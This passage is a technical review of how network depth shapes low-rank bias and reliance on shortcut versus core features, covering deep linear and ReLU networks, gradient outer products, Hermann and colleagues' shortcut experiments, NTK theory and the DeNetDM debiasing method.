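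Depth also does not create structure that the data lack. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies a single training step and finds that a layer's position affects how strongly that step changes the learned features. The step gives an advantage only if the data contain low-rank structure relevant to the task.

### Low rank in nonlinear networks

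Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in networks of the usual nonlinear kind. They measured effective rank, the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to sum to 1:

$$\rho = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i, \qquad \bar\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

This is highest when all the singular values are equal and zero when only one is left. For the two signals with targets of 2 and 1, at the moment shown in the first table, it is 0.64 with one layer, 0.41 with two and 0.16 with three.

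Huh and colleagues measured the effective rank of a table of similarities between the activations that different inputs produce just before the final layer. Randomly initialised networks with more layers had a lower effective rank, whether they were linear or used ReLUs. The pattern remained after training and appeared with five other nonlinear functions, including tanh. In linear networks, it also appeared with five optimisers and with a random search that used no gradients.

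Huh and colleagues tested whether deeper networks end with a low rank only because they start with one. They gave shallower linear networks starting weights with the same distribution as those of a 32-layer network, and the shallower networks still ended with a higher effective rank. They conjecture that low-rank solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings in a deeper network, so most search methods are likely to find one. This conjecture is about where solutions lie, while the growth equation describes the path that gradient descent takes, so both could be true.

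Adding nonlinear layers also increases what a network can compute. To avoid this, Huh and colleagues replaced single layers of an image classifier with stacks of linear layers that can be multiplied together into one layer. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, stacks of four raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5%, but stacks of eight raised it only to 61.5%. On ImageNet, doubling the linear layers raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the eight-layer AlexNet, 0.9 for ResNet10 and 0.4 for ResNet18, with no noticeable gain from ResNet34 onwards. A stronger preference for low rank seems to help shallow networks but to be useless or harmful in networks that are already deep.

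In the image classifiers, the effective rank of the weights first fell during training and then rose. This doesn't fit the linear theory, in which channels appear one after another and the rank rises from the start. Huh and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumptions about starting weights and very small training steps may not hold in practice.

Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of activations, which doesn't show how much the output depends on any feature. They claim only that the activations are simpler, and make no claim about the function the network computes.

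### Where ReLU networks don't minimise rank

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, found a case in which gradient descent avoids a low-rank solution. The network has two weight layers and two hidden units, and it learns two examples whose inputs point strictly between 90° and 180° apart. A solution with a rank-1 first weight matrix exists, but it requires the two units' weights to point in exactly opposite directions, with each unit active for only one example.

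Training from small weights keeps the weight matrix from reaching rank 1. Once a unit responds to only one example, its weights move only in the direction of that input. The two inputs are not opposite, so the units' weights cannot end up opposite, and the matrix has rank 2. Timor and colleagues proved this for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then ran 288 simulations. None of the 79 that reached negligible error came close to rank 1.

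For very deep ReLU networks they proved a result in the other direction. Suppose a network with $k$ layers fits the data and no layer has a total weight size (the square root of its summed squared weights) above $B$. Consider a deeper network with $k'$ layers that fits the same data with the smallest possible weights. Under mild conditions on the data, its layers satisfy

$$\frac{1}{k'}\sum_{i=1}^{k'} \frac{\text{largest singular value of } W_i}{\text{total weight size of } W_i} \;\ge\; \left(\frac1B\right)^{k/k'}.$$

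The ratio equals 1 only for a matrix of rank 1. With $k=3$ and $B=3$, the guaranteed average is 0.58 for 6 layers, 0.90 for 30 and 0.99 for 300. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training towards such solutions but doesn't guarantee them.

The proof shows why this reveals little about reliance on features. It compares the deep network with one that computes the answer in its first $k$ layers and then passes a single number through the rest. These later layers have rank 1 no matter how many inputs the answer depends on. For example, a network that adds up ten positive inputs with equal weights and passes the sum through thirty layers has rank 1 throughout, yet it relies on all ten inputs equally.

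Later work defines rank for the whole function. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that training infinitely deep networks with a penalty on squared weights favours functions of low rank. One measure of this is the bottleneck rank, roughly the smallest number of intermediate values from which the output can be computed, so a function that sums ten inputs has a bottleneck rank of 1.

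### Residual connections

In this theory, low rank requires less weight because every layer must use weights just to pass information on, and fewer channels need fewer weights. That reason doesn't seem to apply to residual networks, because their running total carries information past each block of layers even if all the block's weights are zero.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, shows that a preference for low rank survives because real residual networks also have an input layer and an output layer without such a bypass. For an infinitely deep linear network with two weight matrices in each block, the smallest cost of a channel with strength $\sigma$ is

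$$\text{cost}(\sigma) = \begin{cases} \sigma & \text{if } \sigma \le \lambda,\\ \lambda\,\big(1 + \ln(\sigma/\lambda)\big) & \text{if } \sigma > \lambda,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the blocks relative to the input and output layers.

One channel of strength 2 and two channels of strength 1 have the same penalty, 2, when $\lambda$ is 2 or more. When $\lambda = 0.01$ and the network has infinitely many blocks, the penalty is 0.063 for the single channel and 0.112 for the pair, so the single channel's is 44% lower. With only one block, the penalties are 0.27 and 0.38, and the single channel's is 28% lower. Boix-Adsera extends the single channel's advantage to nonlinear residual networks for suitable settings of $\lambda$. Like the result for very deep ReLU networks, this concerns the smallest weights that would work, and training may not find them.

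*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), which shares its main title with a paper by Gissin and colleagues, studies a simplified model of a classifier in which the activations entering the final layers can take any value. After long training, effective rank fell steadily as the number of layers increased. Training often produced a low-rank solution even though another solution separated the classes by a clearly larger margin. The paper also suggests that larger starting weights may lead to a higher rank.

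*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) does not assume a balanced start. It studies the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, which gradient-based local explanations also use. If the pattern of active units stays fixed, a ReLU network's Jacobian is a product of one matrix per layer. The paper proves that the largest singular values of such products separate exponentially with depth, even before training. For example, if the largest singular value grew 20% more than the next at every layer, it would be about 6 times as large as the next after 10 layers and about 9,100 times as large after 50. The experiments also kept the pattern of active units fixed, so they leave out the switching that made gradient descent avoid rank 1 in the network with two hidden units.

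### The average gradient outer product

To connect rank with feature importance, one needs a measure that covers both. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use the average gradient outer product. For each of $n$ training examples, they take the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, multiply every pair of its entries, and average the results:

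$$M = \frac1n \sum_{p=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_p)\, \nabla f(x_p)^\top.$$

This matrix is a global measure built from local gradients. Each diagonal entry is a feature's mean squared gradient, which is the square of Horel and colleagues' score before that score is rescaled. The other entries show whether the output's sensitivities to two features rise and fall together.

$M$ can have low rank even when its diagonal is spread evenly over many inputs. If $f$ is the sum of ten inputs, every gradient is a list of ten ones and every entry of $M$ is 1. The matrix has rank 1, yet the diagonal gives each input an equal 10%. For the earlier example $f = x_1x_2$, the diagonal is also flat, but $M$ has rank 2. Low rank means that the output depends on few combinations of inputs, but each combination can include many inputs, so only the diagonal shows whether the output depends on few inputs.

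Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that every layer of a trained network comes to match this matrix. Let $W_i$ be the weights of layer $i$, and let $M_i$ be the matrix above with gradients taken with respect to that layer's inputs. Their claim is

$$W_i^\top W_i \propto M_i.$$

The $j$-th diagonal entry on the left is the sum of the squared weights on input $j$, so the claim implies that a layer puts large weights on the inputs to which the output is most sensitive. Larger weights make the output even more sensitive to those inputs, much as a strong signal speeds up its own growth in a deep linear network.

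They tested this on 121 classification tasks, using ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85, and the trained weights resembled $M_i$ more than they resembled the starting weights. In four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was above 0.97. The proofs cover only special cases, such as training one layer at a time from zero, so the evidence for ordinary training of all layers together is these correlations. In the 121 tasks, the first layer also started near zero, which reduces the influence of the starting weights and may make the match closer than it would be with standard starting weights.

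The measure can show when a network relies heavily on a few features. One network learned to tell planes from trucks in pictures with a small star in one corner, black for planes and gold for trucks. Both matrices gave nearly all the importance to the star. Another network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, and its matrix unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eye region in the same way lowered it by 27.2 points. This test is stronger evidence than the correlations because it measures how changing a feature affects the trained network's decisions.

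Unlike these experiments, *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) compares depths, by adding linear layers to a shallow ReLU network trained with weight decay. It proves that a network that fits the data with the smallest possible weights must have a gradient matrix of low effective rank, and that the upper limit on this rank falls as linear layers are added. In experiments on artificial data, networks trained by standard methods also had low effective rank, and their main directions closely matched those of the function that generated the data.

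This result comes closer than the others for nonlinear networks to showing a direct effect of depth on global importance. But a single direction can include every input, as it does when $f$ is the sum of ten inputs. To find out whether added layers also make a network rely on fewer inputs, researchers would have to put all inputs on the same scale, compare the diagonals of $M$ across depths, and then test the top-ranked inputs by changing them.

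## Varying depth when an easy feature competes with a better one

A more direct way to study depth is to train networks with different numbers of layers on the same data and measure which of two features they rely on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment, using a core feature that predicted the label better and a shortcut feature that was slightly less reliable but much easier for a network to pick up. Deeper networks relied more on the shortcut.

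Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the labels in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Texture is highly available in photographs, for example, and many image classifiers rely on it more than on shape. Such a classifier might label a hairless cat as an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

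Earlier accounts of why networks neglect useful features, such as simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple rules first, did not make this distinction. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes an experiment on simplicity bias by Shah and colleagues. A single threshold on one coordinate separated the two classes. A second coordinate also predicted the label, but it split the examples into three bands, so it required more than one threshold. Networks relied on the simpler coordinate, even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin.

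Pezeshki and colleagues proposed another explanation of shortcut learning, gradient starvation, for networks trained with cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers. Once one feature lets the network classify an example confidently, that example's gradient nearly vanishes, and other useful features get too little gradient to develop. They defined a "strength" that determines which features dominate. Hermann and colleagues object that this strength mixes predictivity with availability. Their networks learned shortcuts while minimising squared error, so shortcut learning doesn't require cross-entropy.

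### The two features

Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two underlying values, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature. Within each class, both values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

$$z_s \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_s,\,1), \qquad z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\mu_c,\,1).$$

The two values also have a covariance of 0.6, so they tend to rise and fall together. The sign of each value predicts the label, and $\mu$ determines how often that prediction is correct. In the depth experiment, the core feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time ($\mu_c = 1.28$) and the shortcut 85% of the time ($\mu_s = 1.04$).

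The network doesn't receive these two values directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The scales $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability. In the depth experiment $\alpha_s$ is 64 times $\alpha_c$, so a change of 1 in the shortcut moves the input 64 times as far as a change of 1 in the core feature. Both features are spread over all 100 input variables, so a ranking of input variables could not separate them.

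The researchers trained on 3,200 examples, used 1,000 for validation and measured reliance with 900 probes. The probes form a grid of 30 shortcut values by 30 core values, each running from $-3\mu$ to $3\mu$. The two features usually agree in the training data but have opposite signs in half of the probes.

### Measuring shortcut bias

Let $\hat y_i$ be the classifier's decision on probe $i$ and $n$ the number of probes. Reliance on the shortcut is

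$$\text{reliance} = \frac2n\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right).$$

The decisions must have the values 0 and 1 for this score to run from −1 to 1, as Hermann and colleagues intend. For example, a classifier that uses only the shortcut outputs 1 only on the 450 probes where $z_s$ is positive, so the first sum is 450. The core feature is positive on half of those probes and negative on the rest, so the second sum is 0. Reliance is therefore $\frac{2}{900} \times 450 = 1$. With decisions of +1 and −1, it would be 2.

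Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible, because it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculate the best possible classifier for the data and subtract its reliance:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

The best classifier here gives the core value about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value. The table shows four simple classifiers' accuracy on new examples and their approximate scores, calculated from these definitions.

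| Classifier | Reliance | Shortcut bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shortcut | 1 | 1.7 | 85.0% |
| Relies equally on both | 0 | 0.7 | 90.0% |
| Optimal | −0.7 | 0 | 90.7% |
| Uses only the core feature | −1 | −0.3 | 90.0% |

A network with a positive bias can therefore still rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut. With a bias of 0.5, for example, its reliance would be about −0.2, which slightly favors the core feature. The table also shows that bias can exceed 1, although Hermann and colleagues give its range as −1 to 1.

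### Bias rises with depth

Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks of various depths and widths on these data and averaged the results over ten runs. Bias increased with depth, but they show the size of the effect only in a colour map. They draw no conclusion about width.

This is a better test of network depth than the comparisons of ResNets and language models described earlier, because the data stay the same and the probes vary each feature independently. Extra layers also increase what a network can compute, but that shouldn't matter much here because the optimal boundary between the classes is a straight line, which even a small network can represent.

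The nonlinearity also affects bias. In networks with a depth of 2 and a width of 128, ReLU and tanh units produced more bias than linear units when both features had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut's scale was 32 times the core feature's. Networks with one hidden layer showed the same difference across a range of scales and predictivities, and the linear ones were relatively unbiased.

A second set of experiments varied availability without changing scale. The researchers passed the core feature through a random network of tanh layers before adding it to the input, which made it harder to recover than the shortcut. Trained networks then relied too much on the shortcut. These experiments varied the number of layers used to generate the data, not the number in the trained network.

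### Whether training stopped too soon

The default settings were a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 64 examples and 100 passes through the data, or 5,000 training steps. The bias could partly reflect how far each network's training had progressed by then.

A flexible network that reached the lowest possible expected squared error would have no shortcut bias. Its output would equal the average label for each input, which changes sign at the optimal boundary. A biased network has therefore not reached that minimum, either because training stopped too early or because it converged to a different solution. In the first case, depth would affect the order and speed of learning rather than what the network eventually learns, much as in the deep linear networks whose training stops before they fully learn the weak signals.

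The difference in scale makes slow learning of the core feature a realistic concern. In a linear model with one layer, a feature's learning speed is proportional to the square of its scale, so the shortcut, which has 64 times the core feature's scale, is learned about 4,000 times faster. Hermann and colleagues assume that only the ratio of the scales matters, but with a fixed learning rate and number of steps, the absolute scales also affect how much of the core feature a network learns. Slow learning probably doesn't fully explain the bias toward the shortcut, because linear networks have the same difference in speed but showed less bias.

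Some of the apparent effect of depth could also come from the size of the signal at initialisation. The researchers used Glorot initialisation, which keeps the size of the signal steady through linear layers of equal width. A ReLU sets about half of its inputs to zero, so the average squared signal halves at each layer and falls to about 1/256 after eight layers. Deeper networks therefore start with smaller outputs and gradients. In deep linear networks, smaller initial weights increase the lead of the strongest signal.

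Hermann and colleagues plot training and validation accuracy for the networks in the grid, but accuracy is a weak check on this problem. As the table shows, a classifier with a bias of 0.7 scores only 0.7 percentage points below the optimum, and with 1,000 validation examples, chance moves a single accuracy score by about 0.9 points. Training accuracy well below 90% would suggest that a network had not learned much of the core feature, but a network scoring near 90% could be relying equally on both features, using only the core one, or doing anything in between. A stronger test would tune the learning rate for each depth, train every network to the same loss and record the bias throughout training.

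Batch size can also change the outcome, according to Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, which mainly strengthen either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network. An example's payoff is how much its own loss falls after a training step. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

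If the network learns the shortcut first, the shortcut can be the safer strategy for each example, even though the core strategy would give better results for every example if all of them used it. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on the whole dataset at once eventually leads every example to the shortcut strategy, while training on small random batches leads every example to the core strategy. Random batches help because some happen to contain many examples that use the core strategy, and the strategy works well in those batches.

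The proof assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features. Li and colleagues found some support for this in a network trained on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. They retrained its final layer with a penalty that removed most of the weights. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, the retrained layer used three to identify the digit's class and a different one to identify its colour.

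On the same kind of data, test accuracy was 98.06% when the network was trained in batches of 128 and 97.10% when each batch was the whole dataset, although both networks fitted the training data perfectly. Colour was still informative in the test images, so this difference is only indirect evidence about reliance on colour. Li and colleagues also measured shortcut bias with their own score, which fell with smaller batches and rose when they added random noise to the images.

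Their results do not address depth, because the number of layers appears in the definition of the network but not in the conditions that determine which strategy wins. Hermann and colleagues used the same default batch size throughout, so a difference in batch size cannot explain their result.

### Shortcuts in images

The image experiments test availability in a realistic network, but none compares networks of different depths. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, each containing a circle and a square. The shortcut value set the circle's colour, and the core value set the square's. The circle's area ranged from one to five times that of the square.

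At the smallest size, each shape covered 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the picture. When both colours were equally predictive, bias increased with the relative size of the circle. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network had a shortcut bias even if the circle was less predictive. This may help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object.

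Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background indicated the same label and fell on images where they conflicted. The gap between the two accuracies grew much more than it would for an optimal classifier. They found a similar effect in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, when they trained a network to predict the label "attractive" and varied how often it coincided with "smiling".

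Making the background less available reduced its influence. Accuracy on conflicting images rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. In this case the local explanations agreed with these tests. Attribution maps mostly highlighted the background for a network trained on small birds and the bird for one trained on large birds.

Changing the background also affected a ResNet-50. Comparing it with the ResNet-18 doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the researchers pretrained the ResNet-50 on ImageNet and retrained only its final layer, whereas they trained the ResNet-18 from scratch.

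### A theory for two-layer networks

Hermann and colleagues explain the role of nonlinearity with the neural tangent kernel, $k(x, x')$, which measures how much a small training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, which makes learning much easier to analyse. The network's output then splits into patterns called eigenfunctions. The network learns each pattern independently, and learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

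For a linear network with two layers, the kernel is the dot product $\langle x, x'\rangle$. For a ReLU network, it also depends on the angle $\theta$ between the inputs, and the researchers approximate it as

$$k(x,x') \approx 0.265\,\|x\|\,\|x'\|\,(1+\cos\theta)^2.$$

They also assume that examples in each class lie very close to the class average. Under these assumptions, the linear kernel has one pattern and the ReLU kernel has two.

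To measure sensitivity to feature $i$, the researchers multiply its scale by a factor $b_i$ in the part of the calculation that determines how much of each pattern the prediction contains. They then compare the new prediction with the original using the alignment $\gamma$, which is 1 if the two predictions have the same shape, whatever their size. The sensitivity is a derivative of $\gamma$ with respect to $b_i$, taken at $b_i = 1$. If the two features have the same first derivative, the researchers compare the second derivatives, and so on.

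A linear network has only one pattern, so a small rescaling can change the size of the prediction but not its shape. Every derivative is zero, and the researchers conclude that linear networks have no availability bias. In a ReLU network, rescaling a feature can change the mixture of the two patterns. The first eight derivatives are the same for both features, and the ninth differs by

$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670}{\|A\mu\|^{18}}\,(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\,\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\big),$$

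where $\zeta_i$ is the sensitivity to feature $i$, $a_i$ is its scale, and $\|A\mu\|^2 = a_1^2\mu_1^2 + a_2^2\mu_2^2$.

The last bracket determines the sign, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of scale and $\mu$. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.9, the shortcut has the larger product once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. Availability can therefore outweigh predictivity, as it did in the experiments.

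The formula does not predict the size of the effect well. When the shortcut's scale is 64 times the core feature's, the formula gives a difference of only about $10^{-10}$, but the experiments showed a clear bias at that ratio. The researchers use only the sign of the difference.

The result for linear networks is also weaker than it seems. In the theory's linear solution, the weight on $z_i$ is proportional to $a_i^2\mu_i$, so at a ratio of 64 the shortcut gets more than 3,000 times the weight of the core feature. By the experiments' measure, this solution would rely almost entirely on the shortcut. It counts as unbiased in the theory because rescaling a feature doesn't change the shape of the prediction.

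Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting the exact ReLU kernel to 50 examples, and the direction of the bias followed the same trend. Those examples were still tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The theory also covers only two-layer networks, so it cannot explain why bias increased with depth.

### Shortcuts as patterns learned quickly

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) consider it risky to assume tight clusters, because real examples vary widely within each group. Their analysis of linear networks allows for this variation and concerns shortcuts that arise because most training examples share a misleading attribute, such as the water background in photos of waterbirds.

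Suppose the examples form clusters whose averages point in perpendicular directions. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, its average has length $m_k$, and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. The pattern that matches cluster $k$ has eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ and, after training, a weight of size $|w_k|$ in the output:

$$\lambda_k = v + \pi_k m_k^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{v + \pi_k m_k^2}.$$

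For example, let one cluster contain 95% of the examples and another 5%, with $m_k = 1$ for both. If $v$ is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.45 and 0.55, so the network learns the large cluster's pattern about 2.6 times as fast. The final weights are 0.66 and 0.09, a ratio of about seven. If $v$ is close to zero, both final weights are close to 1. The lasting imbalance therefore depends on variation within clusters, which Hermann and colleagues assume is absent in their theory.

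Lim and colleagues examine another common explanation for shortcuts, that cross-entropy keeps pushing examples further from the decision boundary after the network has classified them correctly. In the linear case, they prove that a strong penalty on large outputs leads to the same boundary as squared error. That boundary still depends on cluster size, so the push for wider margins cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

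To test the idea in nonlinear networks, researchers measured how closely a set of labels matches the patterns the kernel learns fastest. In a pretrained ResNet-18, "shortcut labels" matched these patterns better than the true labels did. On the Waterbirds dataset, the shortcut labels classed only waterbirds on water as waterbirds.

This evidence is modest. The researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, and on Waterbirds those predictions matched the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and the true labels about 82%. In one test on the same data, the difference in the kernel measure averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.045. The result was clearer for digits with a patch added in one corner, where larger patches matched the fast patterns more closely.

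The experiments used two-layer networks for simple images and ResNet-18 for photographs, so they don't isolate the effect of depth. The theory implies that adding layers to an infinitely wide linear network multiplies the whole kernel by a constant. The network then learns every pattern faster by the same factor, and the eigenvalues in the example keep the ratio of 1.45 to 0.55 at any depth.

In deep linear networks that start from small weights, by contrast, adding layers increases the lead of the strongest signals. This effect requires the kernel to change during training, whereas in the theory for infinitely wide networks the kernel stays fixed. If the same mechanism caused the increase in bias that Hermann and colleagues observed, the increase should shrink as networks become wider and their kernels more stable. Training networks across a grid of depths and widths could test this prediction,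 provided the starting weights and learning rate suited each network.

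## Deep and shallow image classifiers trained on biased data

Hermann and colleagues trained networks of different depths on artificial inputs. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar claim about image classifiers, that deeper networks tend to rely on shortcut features while shallower ones are more likely to learn core features. It uses this difference to remove bias by training a deep and a shallow network together so that the deep one learns the shortcut.

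Their simplest test is Colored MNIST, in which each handwritten digit usually appears in its own colour. The digit's shape is the core feature and the colour is the shortcut. Most training images are "aligned", meaning they follow the colour rule, and 0.5% to 5% are "conflicting", meaning they have some other colour. A network that uses only colour gets nearly every conflicting image wrong, so accuracy on these images is a good measure of how much a network relies on colour.

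### The argument from rank

The theory treats each attribute of an image, such as colour or shape, as needing a certain number of independent directions in a layer's activations. This number is the attribute's rank, $r_i$. It assumes that all the attributes are equally informative about the label. The probability that attribute $i$ is still present at layer $d$ is then supposed to satisfy

$$\pi_i(d) = O\big(\rho_d\, r_i^{-d}\big),$$

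where $\rho_d$ is the effective rank of that layer's activations and $O$ means "at most a constant multiple of". If the bound were exact, an attribute of rank 4 would be half as likely to be present as one of rank 2 at the first layer, and 1/32 as likely at the fifth.

The intuition starts from Huh and colleagues' finding that deeper layers have fewer directions available. If one attribute needs 10 directions and another needs 15, a layer with 30 can hold both, but a layer with 10 can hold only the first. If both attributes predict the label equally well, the network can predict it just as well without the second.

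This is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. It treats each layer as removing a fixed share of the directions at random. One lemma states that survival becomes more likely as rank increases, and the next states that it becomes less likely, although both are derived from the same formula. The last step replaces $(1 + 1/r)^d$ with $r^{-d}$. For $r = 10$ and $d = 2$, the first expression is 1.21 and the second is 0.01.

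A simpler calculation does give the intended result, that the low-rank attribute's advantage grows with depth. If each layer removes each direction with probability $\varepsilon$, and an attribute of rank $r$ is useful only when all $r$ of its directions survive, it survives $d$ layers with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{rd}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, attributes of rank 1 and rank 3 have a 73% and 39% chance of surviving three layers, and a 59% and 21% chance of surviving five. But training doesn't remove directions at random, since it tends to keep those that reduce the loss.

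The datasets also violate the assumption that features are equally informative. In Colored MNIST, shape always determines the label, while colour is wrong for every conflicting image. A network that relies only on colour misclassifies those images, so learning shape would still reduce its training error. The theorem does not cover this trade-off between predictivity and availability, which Hermann and colleagues studied experimentally.

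Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues also do not prove that shortcuts have lower rank than core features. Their other theorem shows that the set of aligned images has a rank no higher than that of the conflicting set. In Colored MNIST the two ranks could easily be equal, because the aligned images together contain all ten colours. They assume that shape has a higher rank than colour because shape requires more information to store. Finally, the conclusion is about network depth, but the formula describes a layer's position within a network.

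### Decoding colour and shape

To test the theory, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues trained linear decoders to identify the colour or the digit from the activations just before a network's output layer. They used unbiased images, so a decoder could not guess the digit from its colour. In fully connected networks with random weights, both attributes became harder to decode as the number of layers rose from three to five, and the effect was larger for the digit. Early in ordinary training, colour quickly became easy to decode at both depths, but the digit was easier to decode in the three-layer network than in the five-layer one.

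They found a similar difference between a three-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-20 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each class usually has its own kind of damage, such as blur or snow. The trend was less regular among residual networks. After 200 training steps, the share of images in which decoders identified the object rose from 18.7% for ResNet-8 to 24.3% for ResNet-32, then fell to 12.9% for ResNet-50. Guessing would give 10%.

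These measurements come from early in training, so they can't distinguish a deep network that learns shape slowly from one that never learns it. Decodability also shows only that information is present, and a network may not use information even when it is easy to decode.

### Training two branches together

The debiasing method has two stages. In the first, a deep and a shallow branch both receive the image. The method adds their activations and passes the sum to a shared final layer $f$:

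$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(\phi_{\text{deep}}(x) + \phi_{\text{shallow}}(x))\big).$$

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and training minimises cross-entropy loss. Once the deep branch classifies images by colour, the shallow branch can reduce the remaining loss only by using another feature, such as shape.

The second stage freezes both branches and trains a third network of any design. One part of its loss is computed on the sum of its activations and the frozen deep branch's, so it learns what the deep branch lacks. The other part trains it to match the shallow branch's predictions. Only the third network is needed afterwards.

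The table shows each branch's accuracy on conflicting images after the first stage, when 1% of the training images were conflicting.

| Images | Branches | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5 layers and 3 layers | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 5 layers and 5 layers | 44.9% | 17.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 and 3-layer convolutional | 3.0% | 38.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 and ResNet-20 | 19.5% | 24.4% |

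The deeper branch consistently relied on the shortcut when the depths differed, but when they were equal, either branch could rely on it, and the results varied widely between runs. This is the best evidence in *DeNetDM* that depth matters. It is strongest for Colored MNIST, where both branches are plain fully connected networks, because the branches for photographs differ in filter size, pooling and residual connections as well as depth. The number of parameters doesn't seem to explain the result, since the deep branch relied on the shortcut whether it had more parameters than the shallow one, fewer or about the same number.

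However, the two branches compete, so a small difference in how fast they learn colour could become a complete division of labour. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much more a deep network relies on colour than a shallow one when each is trained alone.

A bigger difference in depth didn't always separate the features better. With a three-layer shallow branch, accuracy on conflicting images was 72.2% when the deep branch had four layers, 80.5% when it had five and 87.4% when it had seven. With a six-layer shallow branch, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 69.6% when the deep branch went from seven layers to eight. On photographs, ResNet-32 reached 30.9% when paired with ResNet-50, while ResNet-8 reached 20.3%, perhaps because such a small network has trouble recognising the objects.

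### Accuracy after debiasing

The next table compares the final network with ordinary training and with the best of up to four rival methods that don't need shortcut labels. BAR contains photographs of actions, and BFFHQ, like CelebA, contains faces. The shortcut is in brackets.

| Dataset | Conflicting images in training | Ordinary training | Best rival | DeNetDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (colour) | 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.5% | 74.7% |
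| Colored MNIST (colour) | 5% | 77.6% | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (damage) | 0.5% | 23.1% | 34.6% | 38.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (damage) | 5% | 39.4% | 54.6% | 56.3% |
| BAR (place) | 1% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 73.8% |
| BAR (place) | 5% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 79.6% |
| BFFHQ (age or gender) | 1% or less | 56.7% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| CelebA (gender) | Not given | 47.0% | 76.8% | 81.0% |

The test sets for BAR and BFFHQ contain only conflicting images, and the CelebA figure is for women without blond hair. Logit correction, a competing method, did better on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 2% conflicting images (47.8% against 47.4%) and on a dataset of online comments (70.3% against 68.3%). Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues hadn't tuned their settings for the comments dataset. They used a small validation set with shortcut labels to tune the two branches, although they describe the method as needing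 no such labels.

The gains show that the method is useful but are weak evidence for the theory behind it, because any difference between the branches that made one learn the shortcut first might work just as well.

### When the label depends on a few inputs or on all of them

Greater depth can also help a network learn the right rule. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Is deeper better?*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on lists of random numbers with two kinds of label. A $k$-local label is the sign of a product of $k$ fixed inputs. A $k$-global label is the sign of a sum of such products over the whole list:

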